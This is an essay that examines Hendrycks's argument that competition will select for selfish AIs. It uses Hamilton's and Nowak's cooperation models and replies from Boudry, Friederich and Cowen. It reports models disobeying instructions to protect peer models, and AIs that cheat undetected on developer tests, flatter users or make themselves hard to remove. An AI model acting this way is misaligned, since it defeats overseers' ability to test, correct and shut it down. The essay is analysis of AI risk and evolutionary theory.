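# Hendrycks's argument that kin selection and reciprocity will not make AIs altruistic

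## What is the argument, and what biology does it rest on?

In the paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on living things. He argues that the systems that spread most widely will tend to be selfish, with little regard for people. An obvious objection is that natural selection also produced cooperation. Worker ants labour for colonies in which they never breed, and humans help strangers. Hendrycks replies that cooperation evolves only through particular mechanisms, and that most of these would lead AIs to help one another but not humans.

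Most of the evolutionary theory needed to judge that reply comes from two papers, one by the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1964 and one by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak in 2006.

### The two premises

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may be a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive. He concludes that the most influential future AI agents will probably be selfish. His lecture slides, *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), make the same argument and add that natural selection makes some misalignment (a gap between what an AI does and what people want of it) inevitable.

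The premises reinforce each other, because selfish AIs would be more likely to take control from humans, and weaker human control would leave more of the outcome to selection. Hendrycks also infers that it is not enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs, since others will build less altruistic ones and outcompete them. Suppose one firm instructs its agent never to break the law, and a rival instructs its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent may break the law very rarely, but it has all the first agent's options plus some illegal ones.

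Hendrycks bases his claim that selection will operate on AIs on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. When these conditions hold, evolution by natural selection follows, even without genes.

The first condition is variation, which means that individuals must differ in their traits. Hendrycks expects many AI agents, because individuals, firms and militaries want different things and will adapt general models to their own purposes. He thinks a single system is unlikely to go from incompetence to near-omnipotence overnight. The argument depends on his being right about this, since one AI without competitors is not a population. The second condition is retention, which means that each generation resembles the one before. Developers modify earlier versions, new systems learn from the behaviour of old ones, and even a model trained from scratch inherits architectures,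 datasets and training environments. Retention does not require biological reproduction. The last condition is differential fitness, where fitness is the rate at which people or machines copy a system, imitate it or otherwise carry it into the next generation. AIs that are useful or only seem useful spread, and those that are awkward to switch off tend to stay on.

These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's own examples of things that meet them include musical genres, legal systems, car designs and web browsers, and he does not claim that all of those are dangerous. What the conditions leave open shows up in the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change that appears in Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025):

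Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is some trait, z̄ is its average in the population, and ω is an individual's fitness relative to the average. The first term on the right is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second is the average change in the trait between parent and offspring, weighted by fitness. For example, z could be an AI's readiness to deceive its users. The first term would then raise average deceptiveness if deceptive systems got more copies and lower it if users caught and dropped them, and Lewontin's conditions do not determine which happens.

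Hendrycks writes that once the conditions hold, the only question left is how intense the selection will be, which depends on how fast AIs adapt, how many varied AIs there are and how hard their makers compete. This seems to overlook the direction of selection, since intense selection for honesty would be good. The direction has to come from the first premise and also from whoever does the selecting, and Boudry and Friederich disagree with him on this point in *The Selfish Machine*.

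### What "selfish" means here

In the paper, selfish behaviour is behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense. An animal's information is its genes. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would become less common than the killers' genes. The lions don't intend to spread their genes. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and puts people out of work has often behaved selfishly in the same sense, even if it has no idea what a human is. The same applies to an AI that helps engineers build better-performing successors whose workings humans find harder to inspect.

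An appendix to the paper gives the example of a worker bee that dies after stinging an intruder. The bee is altruistic when viewed as an individual but selfish when viewed as a carrier of information, because the sting protects a queen and siblings who carry much of the same information. Hendrycks adopts the second view, and for simplicity he calls AIs selfish if they are altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans. Evidence of altruism in AIs therefore counts against his argument only if the altruism extends to humans.

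If selfishness means spreading one's own information, then nearly everything that evolves is selfish, since a trait that reliably reduced its own spread would disappear. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a study page on the textbook's website, comes close to saying this when it states that organisms can be altruistic towards relatives but that selection at the level of information has no similar mechanism. This definition makes the first premise very safe, but also not very alarming. A plant that feeds its pollinators is spreading its own information, for example, and the pollinators benefit. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a longer survey that draws heavily on the paper, defines selfish traits more narrowly, as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Selfishness in this sense should worry people, but the premise then needs an argument, because it is no longer nearly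 true by definition.

Hendrycks also separates altruism from cooperation. In biology, altruism means raising another's fitness while lowering one's own. Cooperation is broader, since agents may cooperate because the system they live in makes competition impossible, because they gain from it (for example, through a fair trade or by avoiding punishment), or because they have an altruistic disposition. A thoroughly selfish agent can therefore be a reliable partner as long as it benefits from the arrangement. Humans might hope either that AIs will evolve to be altruistic towards us or that AIs will find it in their interest to cooperate with us.

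### The objection from nature

Hendrycks gives reasonable examples for the objection that natural selection has produced altruistic organisms and so might also produce helpful AIs. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed that night. Sterile worker ants and wasps forage, guard the queen and tend larvae. In some chain-forming bacteria, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply nitrogen to the rest.

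Hendrycks responds by asking what made the altruism evolve in each case and whether that cause would operate between AIs and humans. This approach is sound because theory clearly describes what happens without such a cause. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) starts from that case. A cooperator pays a cost c so that someone else receives a benefit b, both measured in fitness. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Suppose a population of N individuals, who all meet each other equally often, contains i cooperators. Each cooperator receives help from the other i − 1 and pays its cost, so its fitness is b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c. Each defector receives help from all i cooperators, so its fitness is bi/(N − 1). Defectors are ahead by c + b/(N − 1) for any i, so the cooperators eventually disappear. The average fitness of the population is (b − c)i/N, which is highest when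 everyone cooperates, so selection makes the population as a whole worse off.

So selfishness is the default, as Hendrycks holds, and cooperation needs what Nowak calls "a specific mechanism".

### Kin selection

Kin selection, the oldest of the formal mechanisms, favors helping relatives because they tend to carry the same genes. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, noticed that biologists already accepted one kind of sacrifice, parental care. A gene for looking after one's young can spread because each child has a one-half chance of carrying it. A full sibling has the same chance, so the logic should extend to siblings and, in weaker form, to cousins.

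To make this exact, Hamilton added up all the effects an individual has on the reproduction of others and split the total in two. One part falls on copies of the individual's own genes, inherited from shared ancestors. The other falls on genes in the proportions already present in the population. The second part, which he called the diluting effect, can slow evolution, but only the first determines which gene variants become more common. The size of the first part depends on relatedness, r, which measures how much more likely than chance the recipient is to carry the helper's gene. Its value is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and effectively 0 for strangers. Relatedness is measured against chance because a gene that everybody already has cannot become more common when its carriers help one another.

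Helping therefore changes the helper's inclusive fitness (its own reproduction plus its effects on relatives, each weighted by r) by rb − c. Selection favours the help when

rb > c

which biologists call Hamilton's rule. Take a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. For a full sibling, rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, so selection favours helping. For a first cousin it is 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, and selection works against it. A half-sibling, at 0.75, also falls short. Hamilton put the thresholds memorably: his model organisms would give up their lives to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins. Between clones, any help that does more good than it costs will pass.

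In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks reverses this inequality, writing that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness. The ratio has to be smaller, as the textbook correctly states. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because when relatedness is near zero, the correct rule also gives no reason to help.

Sterile ants are the standard illustration of kin selection. According to *Evolution of Cooperation*, a 2013 article on combining kin selection with reciprocity, a worker gains by helping the queen because the queen passes on genes that the two share. This explanation is disputed. Nowak himself, with Tarnita and Wilson, later attacked inclusive fitness as the explanation of insect societies, and their 2010 paper *The Evolution of Eusociality* describes the theory's "rise and fall". The dispute has limited bearing on Hendrycks's argument, because on either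 account the worker is serving her own colony, so ants offer no precedent for self-sacrifice on behalf of a different kind of creature.

Nowak notes that later versions of the theory cover any correlation between the traits of those who interact, not just one due to shared ancestors. This makes the theory usable outside biology, including for AIs, which can resemble each other even though they have no genes.

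### Reciprocity and groups

Animals also help non-relatives, and here Nowak's other rules come in. Direct reciprocity means helping a partner who is likely to return the help in later encounters. Let w be the probability that the same two individuals meet again, so that a pair interacts 1/(1 − w) times on average. Two players who use tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) each earn b − c every round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) altogether. A permanent defector who meets a tit-for-tat player collects b once and nothing afterwards. Reciprocators hold their ground when the first sum is bigger than b, and this simplifies to

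w > c/b

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, an established population of reciprocators can resist defectors if the chance of another meeting exceeds one third. To win from an even mixture of the two, reciprocators need that chance to exceed one half.

Where partners seldom meet twice, reputation can do the same work. Indirect reciprocity means helping in order to earn a reputation that brings help from third parties. Let q be the probability that a potential helper knows the other's reputation, and suppose that cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. A cooperator among cooperators earns b − c per round. A defector among them still gets b from those who have not heard, which comes to b(1 − q). Cooperation is the better strategy when

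q > c/b

Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and reputation to money. One example from the textbook is cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish but can cheat by eating their mucus. The larger fish cooperate more with cleaners that have a good record.

Animal behavior does not divide as neatly as the formulas do, and vampire bats have been used as an example of both direct and indirect reciprocity. *Five Ways to Solve the Dilemma*, the opening chapter of the book *SuperCooperators* by Nowak and the science writer Roger Highfield, treats them as direct reciprocators, because experiments suggest that a bat is more likely to share blood with one that has fed it before. In the textbook, Hendrycks classifies them as indirect reciprocators, because they share more readily with unrelated bats known to be reliable donors, and he mentions that they also feed their kin.

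Group selection is selection in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. In the model that Nowak uses, individuals reproduce according to their payoffs and their offspring stay in the group. A group that grows large enough can split, and another group then dies out to make room. Inside any mixed group, defectors breed faster. But groups made up of cooperators grow faster and split more often. With n as the maximum group size and m as the number of groups, and assuming weak selection and rare splitting, cooperation evolves when

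b/c > 1 + n/m

The reason is easier to see with the terms rearranged as m(b − c) > nc. The left side is cooperators' advantage in competition between groups, which grows with the number of groups. The right side is what they lose to defectors within a group, which grows with group size. If b is 3 and c is 1, the maximum group size must be less than twice the number of groups. With a maximum size of ten, the condition holds for ten groups but not for three. Biologists have argued about group selection for decades, and Hendrycks concedes in the textbook that most proposed examples are highly contested, including his own example of chimpanzees that cooperate within their troop and attack neighbouring troops.

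Nowak has a fifth rule, for populations in which individuals interact only with their neighbours in a network. Cooperators can then survive in clusters if b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours. Hendrycks cites Nowak's paper but leaves this rule out.

Each of these rules requires the benefit-to-cost ratio to exceed a threshold, which depends on how alike the helper and recipient are, how often they meet, what they know of each other's record, or how the population divides into groups. Nowak draws an optimistic conclusion from this and suggests "natural cooperation" as a third fundamental principle of evolution beside mutation and selection. Hendrycks uses the same results to ask what the ratio and threshold would be when one party is a human and the other is an AI far more capable than any human.

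### Hendrycks's list

The paper names eight mechanisms that could foster cooperation. Four of them, described above, are direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity, kin selection and group selection. The fifth is morality and reason, the hope that more intelligent agents will come to see that harming others is wrong, much as people have come to think that the interests of a wider group count. Hendrycks expects these five to do little for cooperation between humans and AIs and thinks they could backfire, mainly because humans will have too little in common with AIs and too little to offer them.

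He finds the other three more promising. They are incentives (rewards and punishments, which for an AI means chiefly its training objectives), consciences (norms built into the agent itself) and institutions, especially alliances of cooperators against anyone who tries to dominate. Nowak's paper gives some reason for caution about punishment. He denies that it is a mechanism for the evolution of cooperation in its own right, because the evolutionary models of punishment at the time all depended on reputation, group selection or networks. Humans can design incentives for AIs without waiting for the incentives to evolve, so this caution applies most to arrangements that AIs would have to maintain among themselves.

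Hendrycks has restated the argument several times without changing its core. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), an essay he wrote for *Time* shortly after the paper, repeats Lewontin's conditions and the point that selfishness does not require malice, but does not discuss kin selection or reciprocity. The textbook gives the fullest later version. It cuts the list to five mechanisms (the four biological ones and institutions), adds Nowak's formulas, and moves morality to a separate discussion of how moral rules may have evolved to solve problems of cooperation. It also describes new ways for the mechanisms to go wrong. For example, powerful AIs might offer individual states rewards for siding with them, so that direct reciprocity between an AI and one government would undermine cooperation among humans.

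## Why would these mechanisms leave humans out?

Hendrycks argues that we will have too little in common with AIs for kin selection to make them altruistic toward us, and too little to offer them for reciprocity to do so. He also doesn't trust moral reasoning to make up for this. His point about kinship is hard to dispute, but the others depend on quantities that nobody knows yet.

### AIs as kin

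Under Hamilton's rule, kin selection favors helping another only when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the recipient's gain and c is the helper's loss. Preserving humans would do nothing to spread an AI's own information, so r between an AI and a human is close to zero. If it were 0.001, the human would have to gain more than a thousand times what the AI lost by helping. Two copies of one model, like clones, have an r near 1. Hendrycks concludes that kin selection would make AIs nepotistic and biased against us. He adds that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

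Learning from human writing does little to make humans count as an AI's relatives. The general theory doesn't require shared ancestry, but relatedness (r) compares the recipient with the population average. Practically every large language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, which makes that writing like a gene that everybody carries, so an AI that helps humans on this basis gains no advantage over its rivals. For kin selection to favor helping humans, the help would have to spread the disposition to help them. Perhaps it does slightly, if people whom AIs treat well write more and later AIs pick up helpfulness from what they write. However, the makers of less helpful AIs can train on the same text, and the effect shrinks as models learn more from each other's output.

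The same reasoning weakens Hendrycks's claim that AIs will have far more kinship with one another than with us. The claim is true of overall similarity, but if the population consists of AIs, a rival company's model may be no more closely related than average, so its r is about zero too. Kin selection would then lead an AI to favour its own lineage over humans and most other AIs. Humans might fare no better among competing AI lineages, but that is a different danger from AIs siding with one another against us.

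### Do AIs favour other AIs now?

Several recent experiments have looked for partiality among language models. Nobody bred these models over generations to help their relatives, so the experiments can show whether partiality exists but not whether kin selection would produce it.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, showed five models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one by a human and one by a model, and asked them to pick one. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models saw each pair in both orders, because many of them tend to pick whatever comes first, and nobody told them who had written what. When GPT-4 had written the machine version, the models and a group of human judges chose it this often:

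| Item | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

With texts by the older GPT-3.5, the gap disappeared for films (56% against 57%). Only 13 research assistants served as human judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Laurito and colleagues also can't tell whether the models were biased against human prose itself or responded to signs of the writers' class or nationality, which machine prose lacks.

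If models preferred machine-written text out of nepotism, they should like their own text best. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this on 21,828 valid choices from the same experiments, controlling for how much the other models liked each model's writing and how much each model liked machine text in general. A model's own text had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would have detected a five-point advantage 97% of the time, so any real advantage is probably small. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from the same company, showed no sign of favouring each other, although a single pair is weak evidence.

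Other experiments do find self-preference. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied models that screen job applications. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports that models preferred résumés they had generated over those written by humans or other models, with a bias of 68% to 88% against the human ones. Żatuchin also re-analysed an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which models answering questions favoured background passages they had generated. But a passage that a model writes about a question tends to repeat the answer the model would give anyway, so the models may have favoured passages that agreed with their answers rather than passages from kin.

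Models can also favor their own group when the grouping is arbitrary. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models questions along with a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label and 17.4% when they were labeled "AI assistant". With human peers the figure was 11.8%, not significantly below the baseline, so the models deferred more to AIs but not clearly less to humans. The researchers then assigned the models to an arbitrary "Group Blue". The rate rose to 16.4% with Blue peers and fell to 4.2% with Green peers, a much larger drop than with human peers. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these effects.

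*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) traces such favouritism to conformity. Chen put agents into small societies with arbitrary labels to play a point-sharing game. When agents saw a history of equal treatment, their favouritism almost vanished. When they saw their own group favouring the other side, agents in all fifteen models that Chen tested this way favoured the other side too. Favouritism based on relatedness should not reverse so easily.

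*Utility Engineering* (2025), which Hendrycks co-authored, estimated how models trade off different outcomes. It found that GPT-4o ranked the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. GPT-4o also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. Kinship can't explain the ranking of countries, so it may not explain the ranking of AIs either. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that giving a job an AI-related title raised models' salary estimates by about 10%, but having a high opinion of AI as a field is different from being loyal to AI agents.

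The most worrying result comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which reports that all eight models tested sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect another model. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may be reproducing patterns in human data or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

AIs' partiality toward other AIs could affect which AIs spread even if it arose by accident. Laurito and colleagues describe a speculative future in which AI agents trade on their own account and gradually stop dealing with humans without AI assistance. Firms that use AI would then win more business and deploy more AI. This would be differential fitness even if the models were not kin.

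### What humans can offer in return

Direct reciprocity works between creatures that have nothing in common, so it looks more hopeful for us. But Hendrycks argues that it lasts only while humans can benefit AIs. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens because we have no strong reciprocal relationship with them. He expects AIs to reciprocate among themselves.

Nowak's condition for direct reciprocity carries over with a small change, because the AI's help and the human's return can differ in value. Suppose that the AI pays c in each round to help a human, who provides something worth v to the AI and stops for good if the AI stops. With w again as the chance of another round, helping pays when

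wv > c

When w = 0.9 and c = 1, a return worth 3 from the human makes wv 2.7, so the AI gains by continuing to help. It can expect a net 2 in each of ten rounds on average, or 20 in total, instead of the 3 it would get by stopping. If the return is worth 0.5, wv is 0.45 and the AI should stop. More frequent meetings wouldn't change the second result, because v has to exceed c even when another round is certain. The condition doesn't include the human's own gain from the AI's help, so even a cure for cancer counts only through what it leads people to give back.

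Hendrycks argues that AIs far more capable than us would find little benefit in working with us, meaning that v will be small. But reciprocity depends on v relative to c, and greater capability could reduce both. If c is only 0.01 when a very capable AI advises a human, a v of 0.05 is enough, since 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, which is more than 0.01. So even if we have little to offer, AIs wouldn't necessarily stop helping us.

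c has to include whatever the AI gives up. Humans occupy land and use a lot of energy. If an AI could make something worth 2 with the electricity that a town consumes, then it gives up 2 by leaving the electricity to the town, even though this takes no effort. As AIs find better uses for such resources, c rises, so we might lose the farmland even if we keep getting excellent advice.

The calculation also assumes that an AI loses what the human provides when it defects. A powerful enough AI might take some of it by force. If it can seize a share s of v in every later round, helping pays only when

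w(1 − s)v > c

With v = 3, w = 0.9, c = 1 and s = 0.7, the left side is 0.81, and the AI does better if it stops helping, even though humans are still valuable to it. Conquerors have often treated productive neighbours this way. This problem seems more serious than the one Hendrycks raises, because it can arise while humans still have plenty to offer.

Humans may not reciprocate either. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,552 people played standard economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They trusted and cooperated less when they knew their partner was a language model. If people treat future AIs the same way, v will be lower than it needs to be.

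Indirect reciprocity could in principle protect people who have nothing to give, since the reward comes from third parties. Someone who is cruel to dogs may lose friends, even though the dogs can't retaliate. Other AIs might likewise take an AI's conduct towards humans as a sign of how it would treat them. Hendrycks discusses direct and indirect reciprocity together and doesn't consider this possibility. This protection would work only if AIs that betrayed humans also tended to betray AIs, because otherwise other AIs would have no reason to object.

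### Mixed groups and all-AI groups

Group selection could favour AIs that cooperate with humans if groups containing both did better than their competitors. Hendrycks objects that the competitors include groups made up only of AIs. A mixed group therefore has to outperform the group its AIs could form by leaving.

Suppose ten AIs produce 100 units of output on their own. If ten humans join them, use 10 units and add 30, the mixed group ends up with 120 and beats the AI-only group. If the humans add only 5, the mixed group ends up with 95 and loses. Most organisations that use AI today are probably in the first position, because people own the machines, keep them running and can sign contracts. They would move to the second if humans mainly slowed decisions down.

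Hendrycks adds that group selection makes competition between groups fiercer. He compares AIs to chimpanzees and expects them to regard one another as the troop and humans as outsiders. But rival chimpanzee troops belong to the same species, so their hostility doesn't show that AIs and humans will form separate groups. Companies and armies already include both humans and AIs, and compete with other mixed groups. If selection acts on those groups, an AI might be loyal to the people in its own organisation and hostile to a rival's people and AIs. The experiments with arbitrary labels also suggest that models will side with whichever group they are in.

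In a comment on *AI and Evolution* (2023), Hendrycks's online summary of the paper, a reader with the username EJT argued that Hendrycks underrates group selection. Groups of altruists usually fail because selfish individuals get in, either by pretending to be altruists or through mutations in the altruists' offspring. AIs might be able to spot pretenders by reading each other's source code, and they would have reason to make sure that any AIs they create share their goals. Altruistic groups could then last much longer than they do in nature. This is a good argument for altruism among AIs, but a weaker one for altruism toward humans, who have no source code to show and so couldn't prove their good intentions in the same way.

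### Would more intelligent AIs be more moral?

The remaining hope is that reasoning will lead AIs to treat us well. The philosopher Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* that people at first cared about themselves, their families and their tribes, and later extended their concern to other nations and races. Many people think reflection contributed to this progress, as it did to progress in science. If so, more intelligent AIs might extend their concern further than we have, and do so before they become dangerous.

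Hendrycks thinks this is possible, but says that relying on it requires confidence in three premises:

1. Moral claims are true or false, and reason can discover which.
2. The true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them.
3. AIs that know what is right will act on it.

If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 51%. But the first premise may be stricter than necessary. AIs could come to care about more beings even if there were no moral truths to discover, just as people who disagree about whether such truths exist can all oppose slavery. Something like the second and third premises would still have to hold, since this broader concern would help us only if it included us and the AIs acted on it.

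Hendrycks tests the second premise on three moral theories. A utilitarian AI, which aims to maximize the total pleasure of all sentient beings, would want us to be happy. But it might decide that humans take up too much space and energy and that replacing us with AIs would produce more pleasure. An AI that followed Kant would treat every reasoning being as an end and never merely as a means. It couldn't lie to us or kill us, but Hendrycks says it wouldn't necessarily care whether we flourished in a world built increasingly for AIs. This case is weaker than the utilitarian one because surviving without being deceived is far from the worst outcome, and because Kant also thought we have a duty to help others.

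The third case comes from John Rawls, who asked what society people would choose if they didn't know what position they would have in it. He argued that they would look after the worst-off, which could be good for humans living among superior AIs. Hendrycks replies that AIs may leave us out of the exercise, since people who try it rarely imagine that they might be a cow. He also cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people choosing in this way would maximise average wellbeing rather than protect the worst-off, which raises the utilitarian problem again.

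Some evidence suggests that current models differ from people in whose welfare they prioritize. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Tse et al., 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Caviola and colleagues in which a single dose of life-saving medicine could go to either a human or a chimpanzee. The researchers varied the patients' cognitive capacities. Language models gave these capacities more weight than human respondents did, and chose the chimpanzee when its capacities were higher. An AI that applied the same standard to itself and humans would put itself first if it judged its own capacities to be higher.

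On the third premise, Hendrycks sees no guarantee that AIs will do what they know is right, since people often don't.

### Kindness as a by-product

AIs might help humans even if they gained nothing by it, because selection produces dispositions, and these can lead to behaviour that brings no benefit. The philosopher Richard Joyce makes this point about human psychology in *The Evolution of Morality*. Humans presumably evolved sympathy because it helped them raise children and keep allies, yet people now spend money on rescuing donkeys. Many people also want to abolish factory farming, at no benefit to themselves, and their concern needs explaining too, though the practice itself may look like a counterexample.

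AIs might learn to help humans while we are useful and keep the habit afterwards, or they might develop altruism towards each other that is broad enough to include us. Hendrycks comes close to allowing the first possibility when he says that reciprocity needs no explicit calculation if helping has become a cultural expectation or a learned habit, because a habit may continue after it stops being useful.

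Current models show hints of the second possibility. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared how ten models ranked values such as justice and privacy when an action affected humans and when it affected other AIs. The more capable models generally had more similar rankings for the two (a correlation of 0.85). If models protect each other because of a general aversion to harming agents, the same aversion should cover people. However, ranking values similarly isn't the same as making sacrifices for someone, and nobody has tested whether either tendency would persist under strong competition.

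Continued selection could remove the kindness. Suppose kind AIs and indifferent AIs start out equally common, and kindness lowers fitness by 1% in each generation. After 100 generations, kind AIs would make up about 27% of the population, and after 500, less than 1%. For humans, 500 generations is more than ten thousand years, which may be why our concern for animals has lasted, but Hendrycks thinks AIs could go through several generations in minutes.

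This calculation assumes that selection can remove kindness to humans without damaging anything useful. If the same disposition makes an AI kind to us and a good partner for other AIs, then an AI that loses it also becomes a worse partner, and the kind AIs may not be outcompeted. Human sympathy has probably lasted partly for this reason. But engineers, or AIs that design other AIs, can look for the useful part and keep only that, which evolution could never do deliberately.

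EJT suggests another way for kindness to survive. An AI that cares about humans could recognise that it is competing with other AIs, devote all its resources to copying itself, and start helping us once the competition has eased. It would then grow as fast as its indifferent rivals, so selection would not favour them. The plan seems coherent, but it depends on the AI's concern for us staying intact as it copies itself, and on our surviving until the competition eased.

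## Does it matter that humans choose which AIs are copied?

Altruism towards humans needs a special mechanism only if selection would otherwise make AIs selfish. In *The Selfish Machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that selection probably wouldn't do this, because humans decide which AIs get copied.

### Dogs and lions

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Lions evolved to kill their rivals' cubs under the same three conditions. The conditions can be met no matter who or what does the selecting, so we can't use them to predict whether AIs will turn out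 aggressive or obedient.

Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two senses of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, to argue that natural selection will act on AIs. But to argue that it produces selfishness, he relies on animals like lions and cuckoos, whose reproduction nobody controlled. If natural selection includes breeding, dogs are a counterexample to his premise that it produces selfishness. If it doesn't, he has to show that AIs evolve without anyone guiding the process, which doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions.

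A population is usually considered domesticated if humans control its reproduction. This is a matter of degree, and house cats barely qualify because most of them choose their own mates. AIs clearly qualify so far, since GPT-4 did not produce its successor by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

AI development differs from evolution in the wild in other ways too. Companies borrow from each other, so lines of descent mix, and engineers make large, planned changes rather than small, accidental ones. But Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that humans choose which AIs are copied, since a breeder can get docile animals even from random variation.

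Hendrycks could answer that dogs are selfish in his sense, since their genes spread by making puppies cute to people. Boudry and Friederich agree that dogs can be described this way, but this kind of selfishness doesn't make them a threat to anyone. To reach an alarming conclusion, Hendrycks needs the narrower definition, on which selfish AIs gain influence at our expense.

Boudry and Friederich do not say that domesticated AIs will be safe. People have bred dogs for fighting, and an army could select AIs for killing while keeping full control over which ones it copies. They also agree with Hendrycks that feral AIs, which copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision, might well come to seek dominance and resist being switched off after many generations.

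### How free are the breeders?

Hendrycks anticipated much of this in an appendix to his 2023 paper. He argues that developers have less choice than they seem to, because they mostly select whatever keeps them competitive. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". His main example is transparency. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the field has since moved to deep learning, which performs better and is much harder to understand. He adds that it may be too late to select against a system once people depend on it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and rebuild it to be secure.

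This is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers will simply get the AIs they want. But it doesn't settle which traits competition will favor, because breeders who compete to sell dogs to families have to breed gentle ones. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers cared about safety and partly because of regulation. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

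Air crashes are hard to hide, however, and they kill the airline's own customers. If a firm's AI wins contracts by deceiving other firms, the firm may be pleased with it. Competition should make AIs safer where buyers notice and suffer the harm, but it may make them less safe where the harm falls on someone else.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can go wrong in more ways than a reactor, and that its makers understand it less well. They reply that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history and still didn't produce selfish animals by accident. Their own example of potatoes is less reassuring, because breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties when a dormant gene became active again. A harmful trait can therefore appear even though nobody selected for it.

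Svarc's *Defending Alignment*, a commentary in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, argues that if economic incentives affect how AIs regard humans, there should be especially strong incentives to build AIs with no desire to destroy us. That seems right, but an AI can be selfish in Hendrycks's sense without such a desire. For example, it could make itself very difficult to remove from a company's accounting system, and the company may never object.

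### Could selfish AIs hide from the breeders?

Hendrycks also argues that humans will find it hard to select against selfishness in AIs that understand their situation, because an AI that knows how its developers test it can behave well during the tests. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI might do this, but object that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to explain. They add that a Darwinian account needs selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers ever selecting effectively against it.

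The charge of circularity seems hasty, because selection can act on differences that arose by accident. Suppose that 90% of models are honest, 5% cheat openly and 5% cheat in ways that tests miss. Developers discard the open cheats. If hidden cheating makes a model look better and gives it 10% more successors per generation than an honest model, hidden cheats will make up almost half the population after 30 generations, even if no model started with a goal of surviving.

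Boudry and Friederich's other point holds up better, because developers would have 30 generations in which to notice. Let g be what a model gains in fitness by cheating undetected, L what it loses when caught, and d the chance of being caught. Cheating spreads only if

(1 − d)g > dL

With g = 1 and L = 9, developers can keep cheating from spreading by catching more than 10% of it. If they patch the model and carry on, so that L is only 1, they have to catch more than half. Even poor tests might therefore be enough if developers were willing to abandon a model that failed the tests.

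### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen asked for calculations of this kind soon after Hendrycks's paper came out. In his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), he wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models and asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, hadn't built one.

One factor Cowen wanted a model to include is that people copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least early on. He doubted that many of us want ruthless assistants, since we don't generally look for ruthless employees. This supports the comparison with dogs, although Hendrycks had already noted that an AI can please people by flattering them or by only appearing useful.

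The second factor is that humans can give AIs principal-agent contracts, which economists study as a way to motivate workers whose effort an employer can't observe. If an AI cares only about its average payoff and not about risk, a contract that makes it bear the gains and losses could in theory get the best possible work from it. A risk-averse AI would shirk somewhat, and people would stop investing in any AI that shirked completely. But such a contract works only if the AI can bear the losses, and no AI could pay for a catastrophe.

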